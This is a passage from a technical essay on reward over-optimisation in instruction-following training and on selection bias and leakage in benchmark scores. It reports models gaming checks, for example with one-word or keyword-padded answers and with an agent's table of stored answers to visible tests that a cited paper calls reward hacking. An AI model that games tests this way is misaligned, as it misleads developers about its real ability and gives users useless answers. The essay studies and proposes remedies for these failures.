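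Some of this pattern would appear even without over-optimisation. When a model doesn't follow a constraint, it fails the check, but its answer is as good as it would have been without the constraint. Following the constraint means changing the answer. Suppose this change lowers quality by two points for any model. A model that follows constraints 80% of the time then loses 1.6 points on average, while one that follows them 40% of the time loses 0.8. The comparison shows that a model with a high IFBench score can give poor answers, but it doesn't show that training caused them.

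Comparing versions of the same model from before and after a training stage is more informative. Yoon's team compared three pairs of released versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. In each pair, one version had been through preference training (DPO), and the other had also been through RLVR afterwards. The RLVR version met more constraints but gave worse answers in all three pairs.

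The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows a similar pattern on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to ordinary requests. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score from 87.3% to 88.8% on IFEval and from 36.3% to 39.7% on IFBench, but lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. The seven-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell from 43.3 to 40.9. The training also included mathematics, code and general chat, so the constraint rewards may not have caused all of the decline.

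### What the verifier's reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the problem. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. The best answer is the one with the highest probability given both the request and the constraints, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer maximises

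log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high if the answer meets the constraints, and the second is high if the answer is a likely reply to the request alone. The verifier rewards only the first term. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" gets full marks on that term, although hardly anyone would reply this way to a request for an explanation.

This shows that a good answer and a bad one get the same reward if both pass, but it doesn't explain why training would favour the bad one. A likely reason is that short answers give the model fewer chances to break a rule. Suppose a prompt requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the model omits it from 5% of sentences. A ten-sentence answer then passes 60% of the time and a one-sentence answer 95% of the time, so training on the results pushes the model towards one-sentence answers.

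Constraints that set a minimum can lead to padding instead. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example in which the request is a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The constraints include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, and the word "interview" at least five times. The trained model's published answer consists of the required keywords in bold, repeated over and over. (The shop should cut the price by 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. A program could check that as easily as it counts words, but the reward doesn't include it.)

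### What happens to answers during training

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and TÜLU 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints of the types in IFEval and IFTrain, and rewarded the models only for the share of constraints they met. Constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93% on average, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Both changes occurred in all five settings.

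Training improved constraint satisfaction the most, and reduced answer quality the most, on rules about individual words, which had been hardest for the models before training. Answers to prompts with these rules also became much shorter. Across all prompts, Qwen3-1.7B's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

One task was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, using "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words with the right marks but defined none of them. Another task was to explain what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model met that constraint with a sensible explanation, but after training its whole answer was "config".

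The team also tested the models on three benchmarks whose criteria cover both the constraints and the content of the answer: AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Across nine metrics and five settings, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. The larger Qwen model with reasoning was an exception, improving on six of its nine metrics. ComplexBench's scores for word use, meaning and usefulness fell in all five settings, while its score for format, the skill closest to the training, rose in four. The metrics overlap, so the 45 comparisons aren't independent.

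Pyatkin and colleagues had found the same kind of loss a year earlier. Their full training method, which did well on IFEval and IFBench, lowered TÜLU 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests with definite answers fell much less, from 84.3% to 83.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68.7% to 66.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

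*LIFT* reports a separate replication with Qwen2.5-7B. Training on IFTrain raised its IFEval score from 71.2% to 76.4% and its IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%. Scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points, which is too little to mean much alone. The answers changed far more obviously. The median answer to a set of held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By then some answers contained empty section headings or one phrase repeated at length.

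### How much of the decline could come from the judges

A judge that rates an answer against the request without the constraint may mark down any answer that obeys an awkward constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Even the best such recipe would look strange to a judge who didn't know the rule. They checked IFBench's prompts by hand, which should have removed outright conflicts between request and constraint, but a constraint can make an answer worse without making it impossible.

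This could explain much of the drop between answers with and without constraints. It could also explain part of the 2.05-point drop that Yoon and colleagues found on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, since any loss in quality from meeting the constraint would affect only the second answer.

A judge's dislike of constrained writing can't easily explain the drop in quality on prompts where the model passed both times. Both answers met the same constraint, so that dislike should affect them about equally, yet quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. The "config" answer is one such case. AlpacaEval also avoids the problem because its judge sees the whole request, including any constraints.

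A language model acting as judge can also be wrong because it often favours longer answers. The rating prompt used by Yoon's team covers depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so a short answer is unlikely to get a high rating. Some of the shorter answers may therefore deserve higher ratings than they received. Adjusting scores for length reduces this problem, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model still lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval after the adjustment. Readers can see without a judge that answers such as "config" or a list of undefined terms are inadequate.

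Tasks with checkable answers provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, first collected mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks that a model had solved. They then turned features of its own correct answer into five constraints, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure, and gave it the task again with those constraints added. Since its first answer had already met them, they couldn't have made the task impossible. (In a manual check of 200 constraints, 97.5% matched the original answer.)

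The 21 models solved between 64% and 91% of these tasks the second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, did best. In a separate mathematics test with 1 to 16 required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

Some of that loss would have occurred with any change to the prompt. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. They call the resulting drop negligible, but for most of the six models tested it was about half as large as the drop with constraints. Rewording lowered scores by 2.1 to 7.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 13.5 for the constraints, so the constraints themselves seem to account for about 3 to 8 points. In addition, some failures were correct solutions in the wrong format, such as a number without its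 unit.

These results show that even easy constraints can distract a model from its task. Qi and colleagues tested existing models and didn't train any on constraints, so their results don't show whether training on IFEval makes the problem worse. The best evidence for an effect of training is the drop in quality among answers that passed both before and after training, along with the lower AlpacaEval scores and the very short answers.

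### Adding a reward model

The most direct remedy is to reward the quality of the answer as well. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with a general reward model. Let V be the verifier's reward and S the reward model's score. The combined reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no credit for quality, so the model can't simply ignore the constraints. The results were:

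| TÜLU 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier's reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval but removed more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The likely reason is that the formula rewards quality more than meeting constraints. If V is the share of constraints met, a good answer that meets one constraint out of three earns 1.33, while a poor answer that meets all three earns only 0.5. A smaller bonus might have kept more of the gain, but the paper reports results for only this setting.

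Relying on a reward model alone can cause the opposite problem. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with Skywork, a leading reward model, raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench. The paper's alternative is to judge answers against a checklist for each instruction. This improved every FollowBench metric when training began from an instruction-tuned model, though Skywork raised AlpacaEval scores more.

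### Having a judge check the user's intent

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes a judge's approval a requirement for reward instead of a bonus. The judge, IntentCheck, is a language model that identifies what the user wanted and checks whether the answer provides it. An answer earns a reward only if it passes both IntentCheck and the constraint checks, so passing one cannot make up for failing the other.

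They measured shortcuts with "trip wires", which are prompts that invite a recognisable form of cheating. For example, one prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and gives "<<title>>" as the pattern. A simple program then checks whether the model has copied the placeholder instead of writing a title. Other trip wires check for dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. None of these checks affects the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid triggering them.

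IntentCheck reduced the share of trip-wire prompts on which the model cheated from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came only from simple checking programs, the share was as high as 65.74%. Because a program detects the cheating, a judge's preference for long answers can't explain these results. But the trip wires cover only four known kinds of shortcut, so a low share doesn't rule out others.

The complete method raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%, while its average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.2%. Without IntentCheck, the IFEval score rose to 90.0%, and a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen this version even though it cheated often.

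The main drawback is having to run a judge on the answers throughout training. The judge in this experiment had 32 billion parameters. When Guo and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter judge, IntentCheck still greatly reduced cheating, but the general average fell to 64.7%. The smaller model also judged some of the constraints, so its mistakes on those may have contributed to the drop.

### Changing the training tasks

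A developer can also write constraints on the content of the answer. *LIFT* does this with prompts that ask for a document on a given topic. A language model checks whether sections discuss the required points, and a program checks rules about language, letter case or word counts. Most of the reward depends on the content, so an answer that meets every formatting rule but covers none of the required points receives very little.

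Qwen2.5-7B trained on these tasks without the collapse in answer length seen with IFTrain. Its score on the matching benchmark rose from 42.3% to 82.2%, but its scores on AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and IFBench each rose by less than a point (from 27.0% to 27.8% on IFBench), so there is little evidence that the skill transferred. The judge also scored only 0.73 against human annotations on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, so a model trained for longer might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

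The comparison is inexact because the two training sets cover different topics. A version with no outline, closer in form to IFTrain's prompts, also avoided the collapse. This suggests that rewarding content helped, not just the document format.

Mixing constraint prompts with other kinds of training is a less specific approach that helps in some cases but not reliably. *Olmo 3* reports an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model in which training on IFEval-type prompts alone raised the IFEval score and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Training on a mixture that included general chat, with a judge's rating as the reward, reached a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval high. But the released Instruct models also trained on a mixture with general chat, and their AlpacaEval scores still fell.

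### Keeping the model close to its starting point

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave an early account of over-optimisation on prompts with constraints. It found that weakening the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, usually lowered the model's average score.

A stronger KL penalty restores quality mainly by preventing the model from learning. Yoon and colleagues tried seven strengths, from 0 to 0.05, on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. At 0.05, response quality returned to its starting value of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. With a penalty of 0.005, Guo and colleagues' models still cheated often unless the researchers also used IntentCheck. The penalty discourages every change in behaviour, including those the model needs to meet the constraint.

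### Rewarding likely answers

The Bayes formula suggests another remedy, which is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues estimate it with the original model, which is already in memory if the training uses a KL penalty. For each answer, they show this model the request without the constraints and compute the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

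where T is the number of tokens. A higher ℓ means that the original model finds the answer more predictable as a reply to the request.

The Bayes formula uses the total log probability, whereas ℓ is the average per token. The total falls with every token, so using it directly could favour a one-word answer over a good explanation. Averaging removes that bias, but it lets a model score well by repeating text, because repeated text is very predictable. When the team added a bonus that increased with ℓ, Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive. Only 18% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71% before training, and response quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the verifier's reward alone.

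Their solution, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards answers whose likelihood is within a set range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. Let ℓ₀ be the average log probability of the answer written with the constraints, and ℓ₁ that of the answer written without them. Both values are computed from the request alone. If r is the share of constraints met, the reward for a new answer is

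r if ℓ < ℓ₀

r + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0

0 if ℓ > ℓ₁, or if r = 0

The bonus α is 0.1 in the main experiments. For a prompt with one constraint, an answer that passes earns 1 if it is less natural than the model's old constrained answer, 1.1 if it is within the range, and 0 if it is more predictable than the old unconstrained answer. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no range and no bonus, but answers above ℓ₁ still earn 0.

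A bonus of 0.1 can matter even when the reward for meeting the constraint is 1, because this training compares answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers pass, the bonus alone determines which ones the training favours. The usual version of the method also rescales these differences, which could explain why every bonus the team tried, from 0.001 to 1, preserved quality.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show the effect of each limit:

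| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) | Average log probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
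| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model again gave very short answers. Without the upper limit, its answers became longer and more predictable, and their quality fell. Only the version with both limits raised constraint satisfaction without lowering quality.

### What CALIF gains and costs

Averaged over all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, while response quality went from 4.51 to 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was 43% of the gain from using the verifier's reward alone. On the three rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons. On prompts where the models met the constraints both before and after training, average quality hardly changed with CALIF (+0.01) but fell by 1.26 points with the verifier's reward alone.

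CALIF needs no judge during training, but it needs two answers from the original model for every prompt and up to one extra calculation for each new answer. It also rejects some good answers. If the original model writes two answers to a request without constraints, either is equally likely to be the more predictable. When one sets the upper limit, the other therefore has an even chance of exceeding it and would get no reward, even if it happened to meet the constraint. Using averages of eight answers to set a somewhat wider range gave similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend much on one lucky or unlucky sample.

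The method also depends on the original model answering the request well. It mostly preserves the quality of that model's answers, which already averaged below 5 out of 10 in these experiments. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters, so the results don't show whether CALIF would prevent DeepSeek V4 Pro from answering "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus of the same size for answers that a judge rated above average. CALIF did better on 10 of 11 metrics for TÜLU 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Response quality was higher with a 30-billion-parameter judge than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for TÜLU 3, and 5.32 against 4.95 for Qwen). But the team measured quality with the rating prompt that the judge had used in training, which favours the judge's bonus.

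The rubric-based benchmarks make a fairer comparison, and CALIF did better than either judge on all nine metrics for TÜLU 3 and on six of nine for Qwen. But the judge's bonus was only 0.1, with no penalty for poor answers, whereas the reward Pyatkin and colleagues used gave a good answer 1.5 more than a poor one. The experiment therefore tested CALIF against a mild judge reward, but not against a strong one or against IntentCheck.

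## How to tell a real gain from a selected one

A developer can optimise for a benchmark without training on it, by choosing what to release. A training run produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and each can run with many prompts and settings. If the developer tries them on IFEval or BigCodeBench and keeps the highest scorer, the benchmark is the proxy being optimised. The winning score is then too high on average, as a judge's top rating is, because picking the highest score favours those raised by chance or other errors.

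### How much the best of 20 checkpoints overstates its quality

A benchmark's prompts are a small sample of those its makers could have written. If a model would pass a share p of all such prompts, its score on n of them has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of

√[p(1 − p)/n]

Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints whose errors are independent and reports the highest score. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. At 85% on IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the reported score would be about 2.9 points too high on average. At 30% on BigCodeBench-Hard's 148 tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the reported score would average about 37%, which is 7.0 points too high.

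Independence is rarely realistic, because checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same items. If the prompts happen to suit all 20, every score rises and the choice between them doesn't change. Only the errors that the checkpoints don't share affect which one wins. If any two checkpoints' errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Benchmark | Independent errors | ρ = 0.71 | ρ = 0.9 |
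|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval at 85% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard at 30% | 7.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The value 0.71 comes from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), which measured 12 families of related models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The family averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart are probably more alike than that. The shared error can still make all 20 scores too high or too low together.

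If the checkpoints differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the errors in their scores are independent. The best of 20 on IFEval then scores about 4.0 points above the average checkpoint and is 2.0 points better in true quality. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a smaller benchmark, the best of 20 scores 7.6 points above the average but is only 1.0 point better.

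Averaging several benchmarks reduces noise less than it seems to, because the smallest benchmark contributes most of the noise. In one family that Yang and Chen trained, a set of math problems made up 8.6% of the items but accounted for 91% of the variance of a two-benchmark average. By the same arithmetic, BigCodeBench-Hard would account for 86% of the variance in an average of the two scores above, so a developer who chose by that average would mostly be selecting for luck on 148 coding tasks.

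Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been with a published lead still distinguishable from chance, given an assumed correlation between versions. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same correction for selection as 5 to 19 independent ones. The correction hardly matters for most leads, since 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked rival on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to distinguish from chance even with no hidden selection. The method assumes that the developer fixed the list of candidates in advance, so its guarantee doesn't hold when developers look at the scores and then make new candidates, as they often do.

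### Evidence from public leaderboards

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. To see how much such testing can help, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. That difference is well within the margin of error, but a developer allowed to publish only the better score would still gain four places.

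They also found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

Contests with a hidden second score show the effect of selection more directly. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, entrants see their score on one part of the test data (the public score), but their score on another part (the private score) decides the winner. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a language-model contest in which a shared model had a public score of 0.856 but a private score of 0.832. One entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a model with a public score of 0.844, so choosing by public score would have discarded it.

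*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports a similar result from a contest on medical images. The best of about 20 adjustments improved the public score by 0.00921 and worsened the private one by 0.00025. Each result comes from a single contest, and neither contest used IFEval or BigCodeBench, but selecting among options that perform about equally well should produce results like these.

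### Leaked and over-used coding tests

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) described three ways that HumanEval and MBPP, then the standard coding benchmarks, could influence a model. Test items could enter the training data directly, and every HumanEval prompt appeared at least 43 times in public code on GitHub. Model-written training data could contain close copies of test items. Developers could also pick checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which Matton's team compared to p-hacking, or trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked.

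The team wrote 161 new problems, called LBPP, to test for this. Adding a popular model-written dataset to one model's training raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but left its LBPP score unchanged. Leading models also scored much lower on LBPP than on the other two tests, though this is weaker evidence because the writers had deliberately chosen problems that a strong model couldn't solve.

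*Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of leakage by training models on 25% to 100% of a benchmark's items. Models trained on more of the items scored higher on that benchmark, while their scores on other benchmarks stayed roughly flat.

Leakage has since become easier to prove. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models (models before any instruction training) a benchmark question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some then wrote out the next test questions in order, with the reference answers. An item counted as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake in one problem, while MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9%.

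Qin's team then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh because a model could have solved some leaked items even without memorising them. It can also be too lenient, since a model may have trained on items that it doesn't reproduce. The 20 benchmarks didn't include IFEval or BigCodeBench, whose prompts and tests have also been public for years.

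New tasks don't remain a reliable test for long. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 software tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. A later benchmark, MaxxBench, makes small changes to 89 of them, such as requiring lower-case file names, and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

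Better evidence comes from models referring to requirements that exist only in the hidden tests. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi-K3.1-Pro did this in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a model might guess some of the requirements, but guessing doesn't easily explain the increase between versions.

### Score the chosen answers with something else

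A developer should first score the chosen answers with tests or a judge not used to choose them. The gain will shrink if it came from luck or from mistakes specific to the original scorer.

For programs, this means running more tests, and those tests have to be fair. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents build large programs while running a set of visible tests, and hidden tests then score the result. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while the hidden tests check both in a single query. The hidden tests are fair because they require nothing beyond the program's description, and a reference program passes both sets.

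Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. Zhao's team calls the whole gap reward hacking. That goes too far, because a genuine attempt at the program with a bug in how its parts interact would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, though its visible score would be just as misleading.

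This check misses mistakes that both scorers make, such as two judges both rating tidy but wrong programs highly. Scoring takes little computation because only the chosen answers need it, but writing good tests takes skilled work. To check a choice between checkpoints, the developer also needs prompts that didn't influence the choice. Choosing with half of IFEval and reporting the score on the other half requires no new prompts but raises the standard error of the reported score from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

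### Using the same ratings without the bias

A judge often rates the same answer differently each time, so developers may average several ratings of each answer and choose the answer with the highest average. Reporting the chosen answer's quality from those same ratings tends to overstate it. Suppose two programs both deserve a 5, and the judge independently gives each a 4 or a 6 with equal chance. The higher rating is 6 unless both programs get a 4, so the winner's rating averages 5.5. A new rating of the winner would average 5.

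Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, remove this bias by never letting a rating both choose an answer and score it. Take two programs with three ratings each:

| Program | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 |

The ordinary method picks A and reports 6.0. Holdout makes the choice three times, leaving out a different rating each time:

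- Ratings 1 and 2 favour A, whose remaining rating is 5.
- Ratings 2 and 3 favour B, whose remaining rating is 5.
- Ratings 3 and 1 favour A, whose remaining rating is 4.

The estimate is 4.7, the average of the three remaining ratings. A's lucky 9 helps it win twice but never counts towards the reported quality. Holdout can still be too high or too low in a single case, but its errors average out to zero if the ratings are independent and the judge's standards don't drift.

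The estimate applies to a developer who chooses with two ratings per program, not three. Shah and Li prove that no calculation from K ratings per answer can give an exactly unbiased estimate for a developer who chooses with all K. With a yes/no judge, the average result of any calculation from K ratings is a polynomial of degree at most K in each answer's approval rate. The average quality of a winner chosen with J ratings has degree J + 1, because the winner's own approval rate multiplies its chance of winning, so an unbiased estimate requires J to be smaller than K.

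Removing the bias makes individual estimates less precise. In the worst case, when the best answers are equally good, Holdout's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of ratings per answer, while a biased method can achieve 1/K. Halving the mean squared error then takes four times as many ratings with Holdout, compared with twice as many with the biased method. For two equally good answers with 16 ratings each, Shah and Li's formulas give a typical error of 0.34 times the standard deviation of one rating with Holdout, and 0.25 times when the developer reuses the ratings.

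If we averaged over 500 prompts like this one, Holdout's typical error would fall to about 0.015 standard deviations. The reused ratings would still be 0.14 too high, because averaging doesn't remove bias.

Rating the winner once more is often simpler than holding out ratings. For best-of-16 with one rating per answer, this takes 17 ratings, and the developer can use all of the first 16 to choose the winner. A holdout is most useful when the ratings already exist.

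Neither method corrects a judge that consistently overrates an answer, because new ratings repeat the mistake. The methods also don't help with IFEval's checks or most unit tests, since a rerun normally gives the same result. Correlated errors also bring the bias back. In one of Shah and Li's simulations, a correlation of 0.4 between ratings of the same answer left the estimate too high by a third of a rating's standard deviation. All their experiments used simulated scores, so they don't show how well real judges meet the assumptions.

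*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tuned prompts. Its method, SIREN, fixes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of test items, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In the main experiments, however, a prompt that scores 90% gets a weight of 52.5% and one that scores 80% gets 47.5%. The resulting score estimates how well a prompt picked almost at random from the shortlist would do. A developer who always uses the top prompt would need a weighting that favours the best scorer much more strongly.

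### Plot both scores against N

The developer should plot the proxy and trusted scores against the pool size, N, because scoring the winner at one pool size can't show whether a smaller pool would have done better. The plot should also include the greedy and oracle scores. It then shows where over-optimisation begins and whether the pools contained better answers than the ones chosen.

When an agent revises one program repeatedly, the number of steps takes the place of N. Zhao and colleagues plotted the gap between visible and hidden scores against the number of steps and found that more steps didn't reliably close the gap and often widened it in the worst cases.

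The plot can't show a fault that the trusted score also misses, or a fall that starts beyond the largest N tested. This check takes more work than the previous one because every answer in the pool needs a trusted score. But one pool of 32 answers per prompt is enough to estimate the curve up to N = 32, since the developer can draw smaller sets from it. Choosing the best N from the curve is another selection, so the final score should come from new prompts.

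### Try new constraint types and reworded prompts

A model may have learned a benchmark's items or constraint types instead of the wider skill. To check this for instruction-following, the developer can test the model on new constraint types from IFBench and close variants of familiar prompts from IFEval++. For code, the developer can change a requirement in each task and update the tests to match, as MaxxBench does.

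Because the new version may be harder, the developer should also test the model from before training on it and compare the gains. If training raised the score by eight points on the old prompts and by seven on reworded ones, the wording hardly mattered. If it raised the score by only one point on new constraint types, most of the gain is specific to the old types.

Even a gain that carries over can make the rest of the answer worse, and this check won't detect that. Writing a new benchmark also takes weeks, much longer than running an existing one, and the new benchmark works best before other developers start training on it. Matton's team acknowledged that releasing LBPP would make future leakage impossible to control.

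### Rate the answer to the request separately

Rating how well an answer deals with the request can expose answers that satisfy a constraint and do little else. For code, the rating covers organisation and readability. As with Yoon's models, the most informative comparison uses prompts where both the old and new models pass.

The rating has the judge's weaknesses, including any preference for long answers. It requires one judge call per answer, plus some human ratings to check the judge against. The judge's rate of agreement with people can be misleading when most answers are good. Two graders that passed everything would agree on 100% of items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders agree on 90% of items, when chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

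### Have people inspect a sample of passes

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a test that checks the wrong thing or a paragraph repeated to reach a word count. They should read answers from both the old and new models without knowing which is which. Without the old model's answers for comparison, strict reviewers could make any model look bad. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches they reviewed.

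A small random sample can miss rare faults. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 100 passing answers, the true rate of faults could still be about 3%. Jarmak points out that small samples also make it hard to measure how well reviewers detect faults. If 2% of answers are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. It is better to oversample the groups most likely to have problems, such as very short answers and tasks that only the new model passes, and then weight the results back to the groups' normal proportions.

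This check takes the most time per answer. At ten minutes each, 100 answers take about 17 hours, and difficult programs take much longer.

### One invented result taken through the checks

Suppose a developer has a model write 16 answers to each IFEval prompt and a judge pick one, and reports that this raises the model's score from 80%, with greedy answers, to 86%. The developer tried 20 sets of instructions for the judge and kept the set with the highest IFEval score. IFEval was meant to be the ground truth for testing the judge, but it became a proxy when the developer used it to choose the instructions. If all 20 sets were equally good and the errors in their scores had a correlation of 0.7, about 1.6 of the 6 points would be luck.

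The developer writes 500 new prompts with the same 25 constraint types. Greedy answers pass 80% of them and the judge's picks pass 84%. The picks pass 40 prompts that greedy answers fail, and fail 20 that greedy answers pass. The gain is 4 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so some of it is probably real.

Next, the developer varies the number of answers on the new prompts:

| Answers (N) | Judge's average rating | Prompts passed |
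|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 77% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 83% |
| 8 | 8.2 | 85% |
| 16 | 8.5 | 84% |
| 64 | 9.0 | 79% |

The judge's ratings keep rising as the number of answers grows, but at 64 answers its picks do worse than greedy decoding. The difference between 8 and 16 answers could be chance, so the developer chooses 8 because it takes half the compute.

The gain with eight answers is still 5 points when the developer rewords the 500 prompts. The score on IFBench's 300 prompts rises from 40% to 41%, a difference of three prompts. The chosen instructions list IFEval's 25 constraint types, which would explain why the judge helps with those and not with others.

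A different judge then rates how well the answers address the request. Greedy answers average 7.2 and the selected answers 7.3, which shows no sign of the damage that training on constraints can cause. But the selected answers are 40% longer, so if the judge scores longer answers higher, the averages could hide a small loss in quality.

Finally, people read the 45 picked answers that passed where the greedy answer failed, and the 20 greedy answers that passed where the pick failed, without knowing which method produced each one. They reject nine of the 45 for reaching a minimum length by repeating themselves, and one of the 20 for the same reason. That leaves 36 prompts gained and 19 lost, a net gain of 3.4 percentage points on the 500 prompts.

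The developer can now report a gain of about 3 points on IFEval's own constraint types, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and no demonstrated gain on new types. Each request requires generating eight answers and judging them, so a user whose requests rarely involve those 25 types would be better off with the greedy answer.
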